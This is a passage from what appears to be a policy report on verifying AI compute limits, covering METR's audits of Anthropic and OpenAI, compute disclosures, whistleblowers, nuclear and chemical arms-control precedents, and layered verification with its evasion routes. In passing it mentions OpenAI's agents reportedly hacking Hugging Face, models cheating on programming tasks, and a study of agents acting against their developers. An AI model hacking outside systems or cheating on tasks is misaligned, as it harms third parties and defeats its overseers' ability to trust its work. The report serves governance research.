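Even so, METR's reviews have found things that the public could not. In May, METR (2026) criticised a survey that Anthropic had used to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and METR judged the survey evidence inadequate, although it agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's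 indicators.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with four outside assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; and Transluce and Goodfire, which both develop tools for examining how models work. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Whether an assessor inside OpenAI has access to compute records or training data depends on that scope.

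Redactions may matter more for claims about training than for claims about behaviour. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a study of whether AI agents might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, none of the companies redacted anything important to its conclusions.

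### Disclosing how a company uses its chips

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project proposes that companies report how they divide their compute between uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that auditors regularly check the records. Anthropic has already published figures of this kind and says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to have outside evaluators monitor them.

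Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, worked out the details. A company would log every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the type of chip and the person or account responsible. It would sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. "Capabilities" research means work that makes models more powerful, including experiments, data preparation and training. The proposal illustrates the categories with invented figures for a company before and after a deliberate slowdown:

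| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, where the results later feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Auditors would have to confirm that the chips they can see are doing what the company reports, and that the company isn't using other chips they can't see. The company's database helps with the first task, but the second requires evidence from outside the database, such as cloud records, purchase contracts and chip tracking.

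Companies that sell shares to the public may have to disclose some of this evidence anyway. In October 2026, Anthropic filed to go public. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, object that the filing left out its contracts to buy computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and want the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to ask for more disclosure. An auditor could compare the total from those contracts with the company's logs.

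Lifland argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI development, short of switching the chips off, depends on such disclosures. Some plans limit what goes into research, such as compute. Others require safeguards and need a way to hold back a company that hasn't introduced them, for example by stopping its large training runs. Under either kind of plan, a company could break the rules by using chips that nobody was monitoring. For example, if a company had to wait three months before using a new model for its own research, an auditor would need to know how all its chips were being used to confirm that it had waited.

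The argument is weaker for a rule that only delays very large training runs, because limits on the traffic between chips might enforce it without a full account of how the chips are used. Lifland replies that companies could keep improving their algorithms during the delay. Once very large runs were allowed again, companies could use all the improvements at once, and models would suddenly become much more capable.

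### Work that is hard to classify

Suppose a developer trains a model to detect when another model has cheated on a programming task. This is safety research, because the detector can catch dishonest behaviour. But the developer can also use it to remove cheating attempts from its training data, which would probably produce a model that is better at programming. The chips perform the same operations in either case.

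Under Dean and Larsen's definition, any work that improves capabilities counts as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety, so the detector would count. If the developer had reported 12 per cent of its compute as capabilities research and the detector took another 5 per cent, the true figure would be 17 per cent, which would exceed a cap of 15 per cent. The developer might also train the detector purely for safety in June and start using it on training data in September, after the June disclosure was public.

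Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count too much work as capabilities research than too little. They point out that counting everything an AI company does would be the simplest rule to enforce. But it would give companies no reason to move compute into safety research. A strict rule for work that serves both safety and capabilities would also weaken that incentive, though by less.

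Dean and Larsen propose that each disclosure describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company classified as something other than capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 10 per cent of the compute in that category were misclassified, the sample would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one misclassified project, though someone would still have to recognise the error from the project's description.

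They acknowledge that their basic method would not stop a determined cheat, but estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, a company reporting 15 per cent could be using 21 per cent. That error may be tolerable if the aim is to slow AI development. Larsen and Dean (2026), introducing the proposal, estimated that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. But the error is far too large for enforcing a limit on single training runs, because a company with 100,000 H100s could use 6 per cent of them to exceed the EU threshold within 90 days.

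### Four levels of assurance

"Audit" can mean anything from a few interviews to a search of the premises, so *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels. Level 1 is a few weeks of outside testing. At level 2, auditors get more time and more internal information, and examine the company's practices as well as the model. At level 3, they have continuing access and check important records themselves, so that even deliberate deception by the company would be difficult. Level 4 is a "treaty-grade" audit.

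METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic seem closest to level 2. METR saw a great deal, but it was working with the company's own data.

Level 4 isn't feasible yet because auditors would have to account for nearly all of a developer's compute without trusting the developer's chips or software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the tools that would help most, compute meters and cryptographic proofs, are the least developed. There are also too few auditors. METR's assessment of one company took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and level 4 would need several independent teams at each company. Finally, the developer's government would have to allow surprise inspections.

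### What employees can reveal

A power meter can show that 10,000 chips were busy last month, and an engineer who worked on the project can explain that the company logged the training of a new model as customer service. Employees may also know that somebody deleted a dataset from the records, or that the company rents a building it didn't declare. A tip about such a building can let inspectors go straight to it instead of searching thousands.

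For these reasons, Erben and colleagues include whistleblower protection among their methods for verifying training compute. It will probably become less useful as AI agents take over more of the work, since fewer people will know what a company's chips are doing.

Existing law protects only some whistleblowers. California's SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, but it covers only those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who maintains the job logs might not qualify. A broader California law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the authorities, but misstating a model's compute isn't necessarily illegal in the United States.

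The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026, and it also protects contractors. It offers limited help when staff in California do the training.

Securities law may offer employees the strongest incentive to report false claims. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects in large cases. If companies had to include compute figures in their financial disclosures, as Dean and Larsen recommend, an employee who exposed a false figure might qualify for a reward.

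On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

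Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether the dismissals were justified. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but METR is none of these. An employee who gives an outside evaluator more information than the company has approved may therefore have little protection, even though the evaluator depends on staff speaking freely.

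### Who pays the auditor

Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. Stan reports that METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The model METR used for the analysis came from the same family as the ones that had carried out the attack.

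Free credits are less of a conflict than a fee, since METR can't use them to pay its staff. But a small nonprofit would struggle to replace $400,000 of computing, and the company can stop providing it. Evaluators also depend on the company for access. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it, yet Anthropic decides which evaluators get access and how much they see. METR also gives technical help to the European AI Office, which regulates the same companies.

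A public body could reduce this dependence by choosing or approving the auditors. In August 2026, California's legislature passed SB 813, under which the state would certify independent organisations to test advanced models by January 2028. Certification could exclude auditors who are unqualified or have conflicts of interest, but auditors will still have a reason to be lenient if developers can choose among the certified ones. A regulator that assigned auditors and paid them from a levy on developers would remove most of that incentive.

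### Public bodies for verification research

Auditors also need better tools, and few companies have a commercial reason to build them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends an AI Verification Consortium led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. The consortium would set up hardware for researchers to test verification methods, run prize competitions and coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data centre. IFP also wants Congress to give the center at least $84 million a year for this and its other work.

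*Open telemetry as a first metrological layer* suggests starting smaller, with an "Open Compute Verification Observatory" run on publicly funded computing clusters. These clusters would share the readings their chips already produce, such as power, temperature and clock speed. A public laboratory has little reason to falsify these readings, so its data could help provide the honest reference recordings that some power-based methods for detecting hidden training depend on.

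## Precedents in arms control verification

States have checked each other's weapons programmes for more than sixty years, usually without showing inspectors how the weapons work. Their record is the best evidence of how verification performs when one government expects another to cheat, although only parts of it apply to AI.

### Counting nuclear material

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to let the IAEA check. Each state declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. According to Nuclear Engineering International, inspectors count items such as fuel rods and containers to see whether any are missing. They may then weigh containers and measure their radiation, in case somebody has removed part of the contents.

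Inspectors seal containers that nobody needs to open, or point cameras at them, so that they don't have to measure everything again at each visit. If a seal is still intact at the next visit, the earlier measurement still holds. The American Nuclear Society's summary of the IAEA's work lists 24,800 seals, 1,563 cameras and 3,011 inspections.

The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. An advisory group proposed the figures in 1977 as provisional guidelines, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* lists the current values, which include 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics think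 a weapon could take only an eighth to a half as much. For the most sensitive material, inspectors aim for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion. They typically visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon.

An AI agreement could define a similar quantity as the number of chips that could complete a forbidden run between two inspections. For a limit of 10^25 FLOP and inspections every 90 days, that is about 3,200 H100s. But 100,000 H100s could complete the run in under three days. Monthly visits to a large data centre would usually come too late to stop such a run, so inspectors would need equipment that records continuously.

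Inspectors would also learn less from seals on servers than from seals on plutonium. Plutonium in a sealed drum doesn't change, but a server in a sealed rack can still run any program its owner sends it. Seals and cameras could show that nobody had moved a chip or opened its case, but inspectors would need other evidence of what the chip had computed.

### The secret programme in Iraq

Until the early 1990s, the IAEA concentrated its inspections on facilities that states declared. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon in secret, partly in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. Other governments discovered how far the work had progressed only after the 1991 Gulf War.

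Baker found the same weakness in Iran, Libya and Syria, which also built secret facilities under these agreements without inspectors noticing. But the system worked well for declared activity. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a declared facility under full safeguards.

Negotiators had left this gap for reasons that seemed sensible at the time. They expected intelligence agencies to report secret sites, thought most states could not build a complete nuclear industry alone, and judged wider inspections politically unacceptable. Negotiators of an AI agreement would repeat their mistake if they assumed that nobody could assemble a large cluster unnoticed.

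In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a template for agreements that give inspectors wider access. States that accept it must also report activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of uranium-enrichment centrifuges. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice and ask to take samples almost anywhere in the country. A state may say it can't provide access to an undeclared location, but it must then make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA in another way.

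The protocol has had few serious tests. Iran is the only state that Baker identifies as pursuing a weapons programme while applying it. Inspectors took samples at three suspected sites there and found processed uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. The IAEA still depends heavily on intelligence agencies to suggest where to look, and its investigations can be slow. For 2021, it had not finished checking for undeclared activity in 60 of the 132 states with the protocol in force.

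Detecting a violation doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop it. In the early 1990s, inspectors found that North Korea had processed more plutonium than it had declared. Years of diplomacy followed, but North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons.

### Watching a factory gate

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a class of missiles, including the Soviet SS-20. But the Soviet Union continued to build a permitted missile, the SS-25, at a plant in Votkinsk that had assembled SS-20s. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railway wagons. The SS-25 had an extra stage, and its second stage was 20 centimetres longer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

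The treaty allowed up to 30 American inspectors to live beside the plant and monitor its gates around the clock for up to 13 years. They could patrol the perimeter but never go inside. They checked any wagon large and heavy enough to carry a banned missile, and eight times a year they could choose a canister, have it opened and look inside. Soviet inspectors monitored a former rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

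Network taps apply the same idea to a data centre by checking what leaves it without exposing what is inside. However, unlike a missile, which has to leave the factory before an army can deploy it, a model can be used without leaving the data centre. Chip factories are a closer parallel. Baker suggests monitoring their gates too, since every finished chip has to leave through one.

Monitoring at Votkinsk and Magna ended on 31 May 2001, when the inspection rights expired, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile and withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019. Inspectors had left years before the accusation, so the United States must have relied mainly on satellites and other intelligence to detect the missile.

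### Data exchanges and New START

US-Soviet agreements before the INF Treaty relied on each side's satellites and other remote sensors, as UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019) describes. The Soviet Union had rejected inspections for fear of espionage. Under the INF Treaty and the START treaties that followed, the two states also exchanged detailed lists of their missiles and inspected each other's bases.

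False declarations are easier to expose when they are detailed. If Russia had declared only its total number of missiles, the United States would have had to find a large share of them to disprove a false total. Because Russia listed its missiles by base, inspectors could expose a false entry by visiting that base. A registry that listed AI chips by data centre would have the same advantage over a national total.

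New START, which entered into force in 2011, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. It was the first treaty to let inspectors count the warheads on a missile directly, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Inspectors chose a missile at short notice. The host draped the warheads in soft covers before opening the missile's front end, so inspectors could count the shapes without learning anything about the design.

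The New START visits stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 President Putin halted access, which led some observers to call the agreement a "zombie" treaty, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That month, the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* reported that no binding limits remained on US and Russian nuclear arsenals and that the two states were not negotiating new ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* mentions a possible informal arrangement to keep observing the main limits, but it was unclear whether this would include any verification.

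Without inspections, each side has to rely on its own satellites and intelligence. The promise in New START not to interfere with the other side's satellites lapsed with the treaty. The draft AI treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a similar promise, copied from a 1972 agreement on missile defences.

A state that no longer wanted to comply with an AI agreement could likewise expel inspectors or disconnect their equipment. Continuous monitoring would at least reveal the disconnection immediately, giving the other side time to respond before a long training run finished.

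### Protecting trade secrets at chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires members to destroy their stockpiles under inspection. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) also inspects commercial plants that handle chemicals with military uses. Chemical companies worried that inspectors would learn their production methods, so negotiators included a procedure called managed access.

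Under managed access, the inspected state can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking for banned chemicals or their breakdown products, so that inspectors don't learn what else the sample contains. It can also ask inspectors to search only some buildings, which they choose at random. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it kept hidden is unrelated to a violation.

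The limit on sample analysis closely resembles the AI proposals in which a sealed computer examines a secret training record and outputs only a pass or a fail. Covering equipment and logging off computers would be much less useful in AI inspections, because the developer's computers are what inspectors are there to check. A chemical company can hide its computers and still show inspectors its tanks and pipes.

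The Convention also allows challenge inspections, in which any member can ask the OPCW to inspect a site in another member's territory and the accused state can't refuse. No member has ever used this right, even though investigators have established that chemical weapons were used in Syria on several occasions. Governments set up special investigations instead. OPCW staff stay ready for a challenge inspection (OPCW, 2025), but the organisation can't start one itself. The *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (OPCW, 2025) repeats that only member states can trigger an investigation.

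One likely reason is that requesting a challenge inspection means publicly accusing another government. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed, and the accused may demand an inspection in return. Routine inspections don't require an accusation. An AI agreement that relied on challenge inspections to find hidden data centres might therefore deter less cheating than its text suggested.

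### A biological weapons programme without inspectors

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially developed medicines and vaccines, and the Convention had no inspectors who could visit them.

In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention but couldn't prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

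Governments later spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would endanger commercial and defence secrets.

In some ways, AI resembles biology more than it resembles nuclear technology. A factory can use the same tanks to make vaccines or weapons, and a data centre can use the same chips for permitted or forbidden work. Bacteria multiply from a small sample and programs are easily copied, so counting either is pointless. The most important difference is that training a large model requires thousands of chips, which verifiers can count. If a dangerous model ever needed only a few dozen chips, verifiers would have about as little to count as they do in biology.

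### Confirming a warhead without seeing inside it

Verifying limits on individual warheads would require inspectors to do more than count covered objects. Before a state dismantled a warhead, they would need to confirm that the container held a real one without learning its design, which is among the state's most closely guarded secrets. An AI developer has a similar problem when it must prove something about its model's weights while keeping them secret.

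The traditional solution is an information barrier. A detector measures the warhead's radiation, and electronics hide the reading and show only a result, such as a green or red light. The owner has to be sure the device doesn't leak the reading, and the inspector has to be sure the owner hasn't rigged the light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, argue that these requirements make inspection equipment complicated and difficult for both sides to approve.

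The three researchers proposed a way to avoid recording the secret in the first place. Their method, published in *Nature* as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), compares a test item with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. It uses detectors in which passing neutrons leave bubbles:

1. The owner secretly fills two sets of detectors with bubbles in advance. Each set holds a negative image of the reference warhead, with more bubbles where fewer neutrons will get through.
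2. The inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the reference warhead and which to use on the test item.
3. A neutron beam passes through each item and adds more bubbles to the detectors behind it.
4. The inspector counts the bubbles in both sets.

For a genuine warhead, every detector ends with about the same count:

bubbles added in advance + bubbles from the beam = fixed total

If the fixed total is 5,000 and the beam adds 1,200 bubbles behind a thick part of the warhead, the owner will have put 3,800 there beforehand. The inspector sees about 5,000 everywhere and so learns nothing about the warhead's shape.

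An owner who wanted to pass off a fake would have to prepare a different negative for it, then hope that the inspector used that set on the fake. The chance of guessing wrong is one half in each round, so after n rounds:

probability of detection = 1 − (1/2)^n

Five rounds give about a 97 per cent chance of detecting cheating. A wrong guess would also produce an image that might reveal something about the real warhead, which is another reason not to cheat.

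*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrated the principle by confirming that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. No treaty has yet required such a system. In 2015, the American Physical Society's *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* reported little progress since the *Nature* paper, and little need for any.

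Comparing two secret models is much easier than comparing two warheads, because the owner can hash both files and show that the hashes match. But the verifier also needs to know that the hashed file is the one on the chips, and how the developer trained it. Matching a model to a reference can't show how much compute or which data went into either. A zero-knowledge proof of training could show both, but such proofs are still far too slow for large models.

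The arms control problem of both sides distrusting the measuring device applies almost unchanged to AI verification. Designers of network taps address it by giving each side control of some parts. Lawfare argues that computer code can make a better information barrier than a human inspector, because everyone can examine it beforehand and it need not retain the data it processes. Lawfare describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic of how jointly inspected code could run on several organisations' private data. Rival states would also have to agree on hardware they trusted to run the code.

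### How long trusted instruments took

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to resolve the dispute. They decided to measure two explosions together, one at each country's test site.

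The first US-Soviet joint verification test took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, that September. The US Air Force transported about 59 tonnes of measuring equipment to the Soviet site. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported that the Nevada test cost $25 million and that its only purpose was to demonstrate the monitoring equipment. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty was not ready for ratification until 1990.

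Ratification therefore came sixteen years after signature, but only about three years after the specialists began working together. Most of the delay was political, since the experiment became possible only when relations improved under Mikhail Gorbachev. Better verification methods can also help make an agreement possible. Harack and colleagues credit new ways of verifying missiles with giving negotiators more options before the INF Treaty.

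A treaty can take effect before the instruments for verifying it are ready. At Votkinsk, the Americans planned to use an X-ray machine called CargoScan to measure missiles inside their canisters. A year after the treaty took effect, Soviet officials still had to approve its technical documents and Soviet engineers had to finish its buildings. According to The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*, opponents of the treaty in Washington used the delay as evidence that nobody could verify peace.

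Amodo Design cites the Joint Verification Experiment as a model for AI. Two states could train a model on a cluster fitted with both sides' instruments, then compare the readings with the known amount of compute. Such an experiment need not cost more than the Nevada test, since renting the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $14 million and a much smaller run would be enough at first. The pilots by Amodo and Lucid Computing could supply some of the equipment, but neither is a joint experiment between rival states.

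### The case for building on nuclear practice

Baker argued in 2023 that states had already handled problems as difficult as those they would face in verifying large-scale AI training. The argument depends on researchers developing secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and on governments setting up a limited verification system that they could strengthen later. Baker did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team.

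On secrecy, Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. Governments that accepted this might also agree to disclose the locations of data centres. On political resistance, Baker notes that the strongest nuclear verification systems all developed from weaker ones. The IAEA first inspected only research reactors and similar small facilities, and the superpowers allowed inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

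Baker estimated how many chips inspectors would need to examine each year for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a violation, using essentially the same sampling formula as for chip registries. Baker assumed 2.5 billion chips, far more than exist today, and a violation that used 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year.

| Annual burden | IAEA inspections | Baker's estimate for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
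| Scale | About 2,900 inspections | 100 to 1,000 large data centres |
| Items examined | About 140,000, plus 25,000 seals | 58,000 to 580,000 chips |
| Lost production, as a share of the world economy | 0.002% | 0.006% |

The formula gives a similar answer for present conditions. If there are 20 million H100-equivalents, a violation needs 3,200 of them for 90 days, and inspectors take four samples a year, they would have to examine about 58,000 chips a year for a 90 per cent chance of detecting it. That seems affordable, since the IAEA's verification budget was only about $150 million in 2022. But the calculation holds only if inspectors can recognise a violation by examining one of the chips involved. That would require the first of Baker's preparations, such as tamper-resistant activity logs, which no AI chip has yet.

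### Objections to the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy often object that AI is a general-purpose technology, while a nuclear weapon has a single purpose. Defenders reply that uranium also has a large civilian industry, which the IAEA inspects without shutting it down. But power stations don't need weapons-grade uranium, so inspectors can learn a great deal by measuring how enriched the material is. AI chips, however, don't change when a developer switches from permitted inference to forbidden training.

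Another criticism is that software is easy to copy. Verifiers can avoid much of this problem by tracking chips such as the H100, which can't be copied like software. This can help them prevent a forbidden training run, but not undo one. Although a state can surrender its plutonium under inspection, it can't prove that it has deleted every copy of a model. AI verifiers therefore need to detect a violation before training finishes.

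Chips also lack the radiation that helps border guards and inspectors detect nuclear material, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out. Particles from enrichment can remain in a building long after the equipment has gone, while a data centre stops giving off heat when its owner switches it off. But the supply of advanced chips is much more concentrated than that of uranium, so verifiers could count new chips at a few factories. This would partly make up for the lack of radiation, but the count would miss chips sold before it began.

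The strongest objection is that better algorithms can keep reducing the compute needed to reach a dangerous capability, whereas physics keeps the amount of plutonium in a bomb within a fairly narrow range. If the compute requirement halved every year, a run that needed 3,200 H100s today would need 400 in three years. Regulators would have to lower the limit to cover the same capability. Inspectors would then have to examine eight times as many chips, and a hidden site would be much harder to find.

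Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed that algorithms would improve quickly and that developers could train large models across many small data centres. They still concluded that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. That answers much of the objection for known data centres, but it is less reassuring about hidden ones, because as training requires less compute, even a small number of missing chips becomes important.

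*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that an inspector can measure uranium without being as capable as the state that enriched it, but has no comparable way to measure what an AI system can do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also argues that arms control depends on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. A compute limit largely avoids this difficulty because operations can be counted, but it reduces danger only if compute remains a reasonable guide to capability.

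Some of the obstacles are political. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed dangerous nuclear activities under international control. According to research Hatz cites, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. According to the same research, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop other states from acquiring nuclear weapons. If the United States proposed a limit on AI training while holding a large lead, China might see it much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

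AI is developing much faster than nuclear institutions did. The IAEA took about four decades to go from inspecting a few reactors to adopting the Additional Protocol, and it gained the wider powers only after failing to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. An AI agreement might have to adapt within months. Baker's history suggests that majority voting could make this easier. The IAEA could adopt some new inspection technology by majority vote, while changes that needed ratification by national legislatures took years longer and still don't apply everywhere. An AI treaty could let its technical body revise compute limits and inspection methods by vote, although states would have to accept in advance that they might be outvoted.

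## Proposals for complete verification systems, and how they could be evaded

Nuclear inspectors combine declarations, seals, cameras and tips from intelligence agencies because each misses something. Plans for verifying AI agreements combine methods for the same reason. They differ on which methods to rely on first and on whether AI data centres should keep running as usual.

### The six layers

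Baker and colleagues use "layer" to mean a group of similar methods that together can check declared work and rule out undeclared work, on both known and hidden chips. In the layer based on power sensors, for example, the verifier uses trusted chips to re-run samples of the declared training and test the declared models. It also compares power readings with the declared work, and tracks chips from the factory to find any that are missing.

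They describe six layers. Any one of them could verify an agreement alone if it worked fully, so the others would be backups.

| Layer | What it could catch that others might miss | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Small amounts of undeclared work | The owner or maker may have compromised the chip |
| Network taps | False reports from a compromised chip | Taps on the busiest links would require redesigned hardware |
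| Power and other physical sensors | Work that never crosses a tapped cable | Small runs fall within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Deliberately false labels, and tampering with equipment | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between people who would not come forward | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Projects that a state refuses to show | Other countries can't easily confirm the findings |

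The last three layers work best when many people know about a project. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. A cheating state could use a smaller, carefully vetted team, but it would also need people to defeat the technical checks. A specialist in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because the change would need several approvals within the company.

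The people-based layers could start with little preparation, while secure chips would probably take longest. Replacing 4 million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At that price, replacing the 20 million H100-equivalents that Koopmanschap and Barten counted would cost $600 billion, although newer chips provide more computing power per dollar.

Taps and sensors could go into existing data centres, but precise monitoring might require one device for every chip. Putting one on each server rack would be cheaper but less precise. Research budgets have been small. Baker and colleagues cite $4.1 million in grants for flexible hardware guarantees in 2024, and an expected $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for a wider range of hardware methods.

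### How independent checks multiply

Suppose a developer labels a forbidden training run as customer service. Network taps have a 60 per cent chance of exposing it, power sensors 50 per cent and whistleblowers 40 per cent. If the three are independent, the developer escapes only when all of them fail:

probability of detection = 1 − (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6) = 88 per cent

Now suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the three checks share a weakness that defeats them all. Perhaps the few loyal engineers who know about the run also maintain the taps and sensors. The probability of detection falls to 0.8 × 88 per cent, or about 70 per cent. Two more checks with a 50 per cent chance each would raise it only to 78 per cent if they had the same weakness, and no number of such checks could raise it above 80 per cent.

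The six layers share some weaknesses. For example, automating AI research would weaken all three layers that rely on people. Taps and sensors from the same supplier could have the same flaw.

The multiplication is also valid only when a cheater has to get past every check. If a verifier has a 95 per cent chance of catching a false training record but a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden site, a state can use a hidden site and face only a 30 per cent risk of being caught.

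### Other designs for an agreement

Harack and colleagues make the pessimistic assumptions that algorithms will improve rapidly, that models can be trained across small data centres, and that militaries and intelligence services will use AI for secret work, which a treaty might have to cover. They judge that states can't verify rules on data centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort, though detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would still be hard to verify. Under their scheme for data centres, states would install simple, single-purpose monitoring devices and build a data centre that both sides had inspected and could use to test secret records.

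Scher and Thiergart rely more on physical access, which they think can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately, while most other methods need years of research. One exception is a version of the guarantee processor, which they think engineers could design and test in under two years and then add to existing chips. Re-running samples of declared work would require a data centre that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order".

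The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, under which the United States and China would move nearly all AI chips to licensed data centres that each other's auditors could inspect. The monitoring equipment would take one to two years to prepare, according to Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed to Plan A and recommended grants to organisations building the technology. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's creators, put the initial hardware cost below $10 billion and estimated that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

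Plan A also asks companies to publish nearly everything about how they train models, though conversations with customers would stay private. The monitoring equipment would then have fewer secrets to protect, but companies would have to reveal information that the other proposals would keep secret.

| Proposal | What it would limit | Trust it assumes | Usable at once | After more work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
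| Baker and colleagues | Work using thousands of chips for months | Devices that both sides have examined | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Secure chips, taps and sensors |
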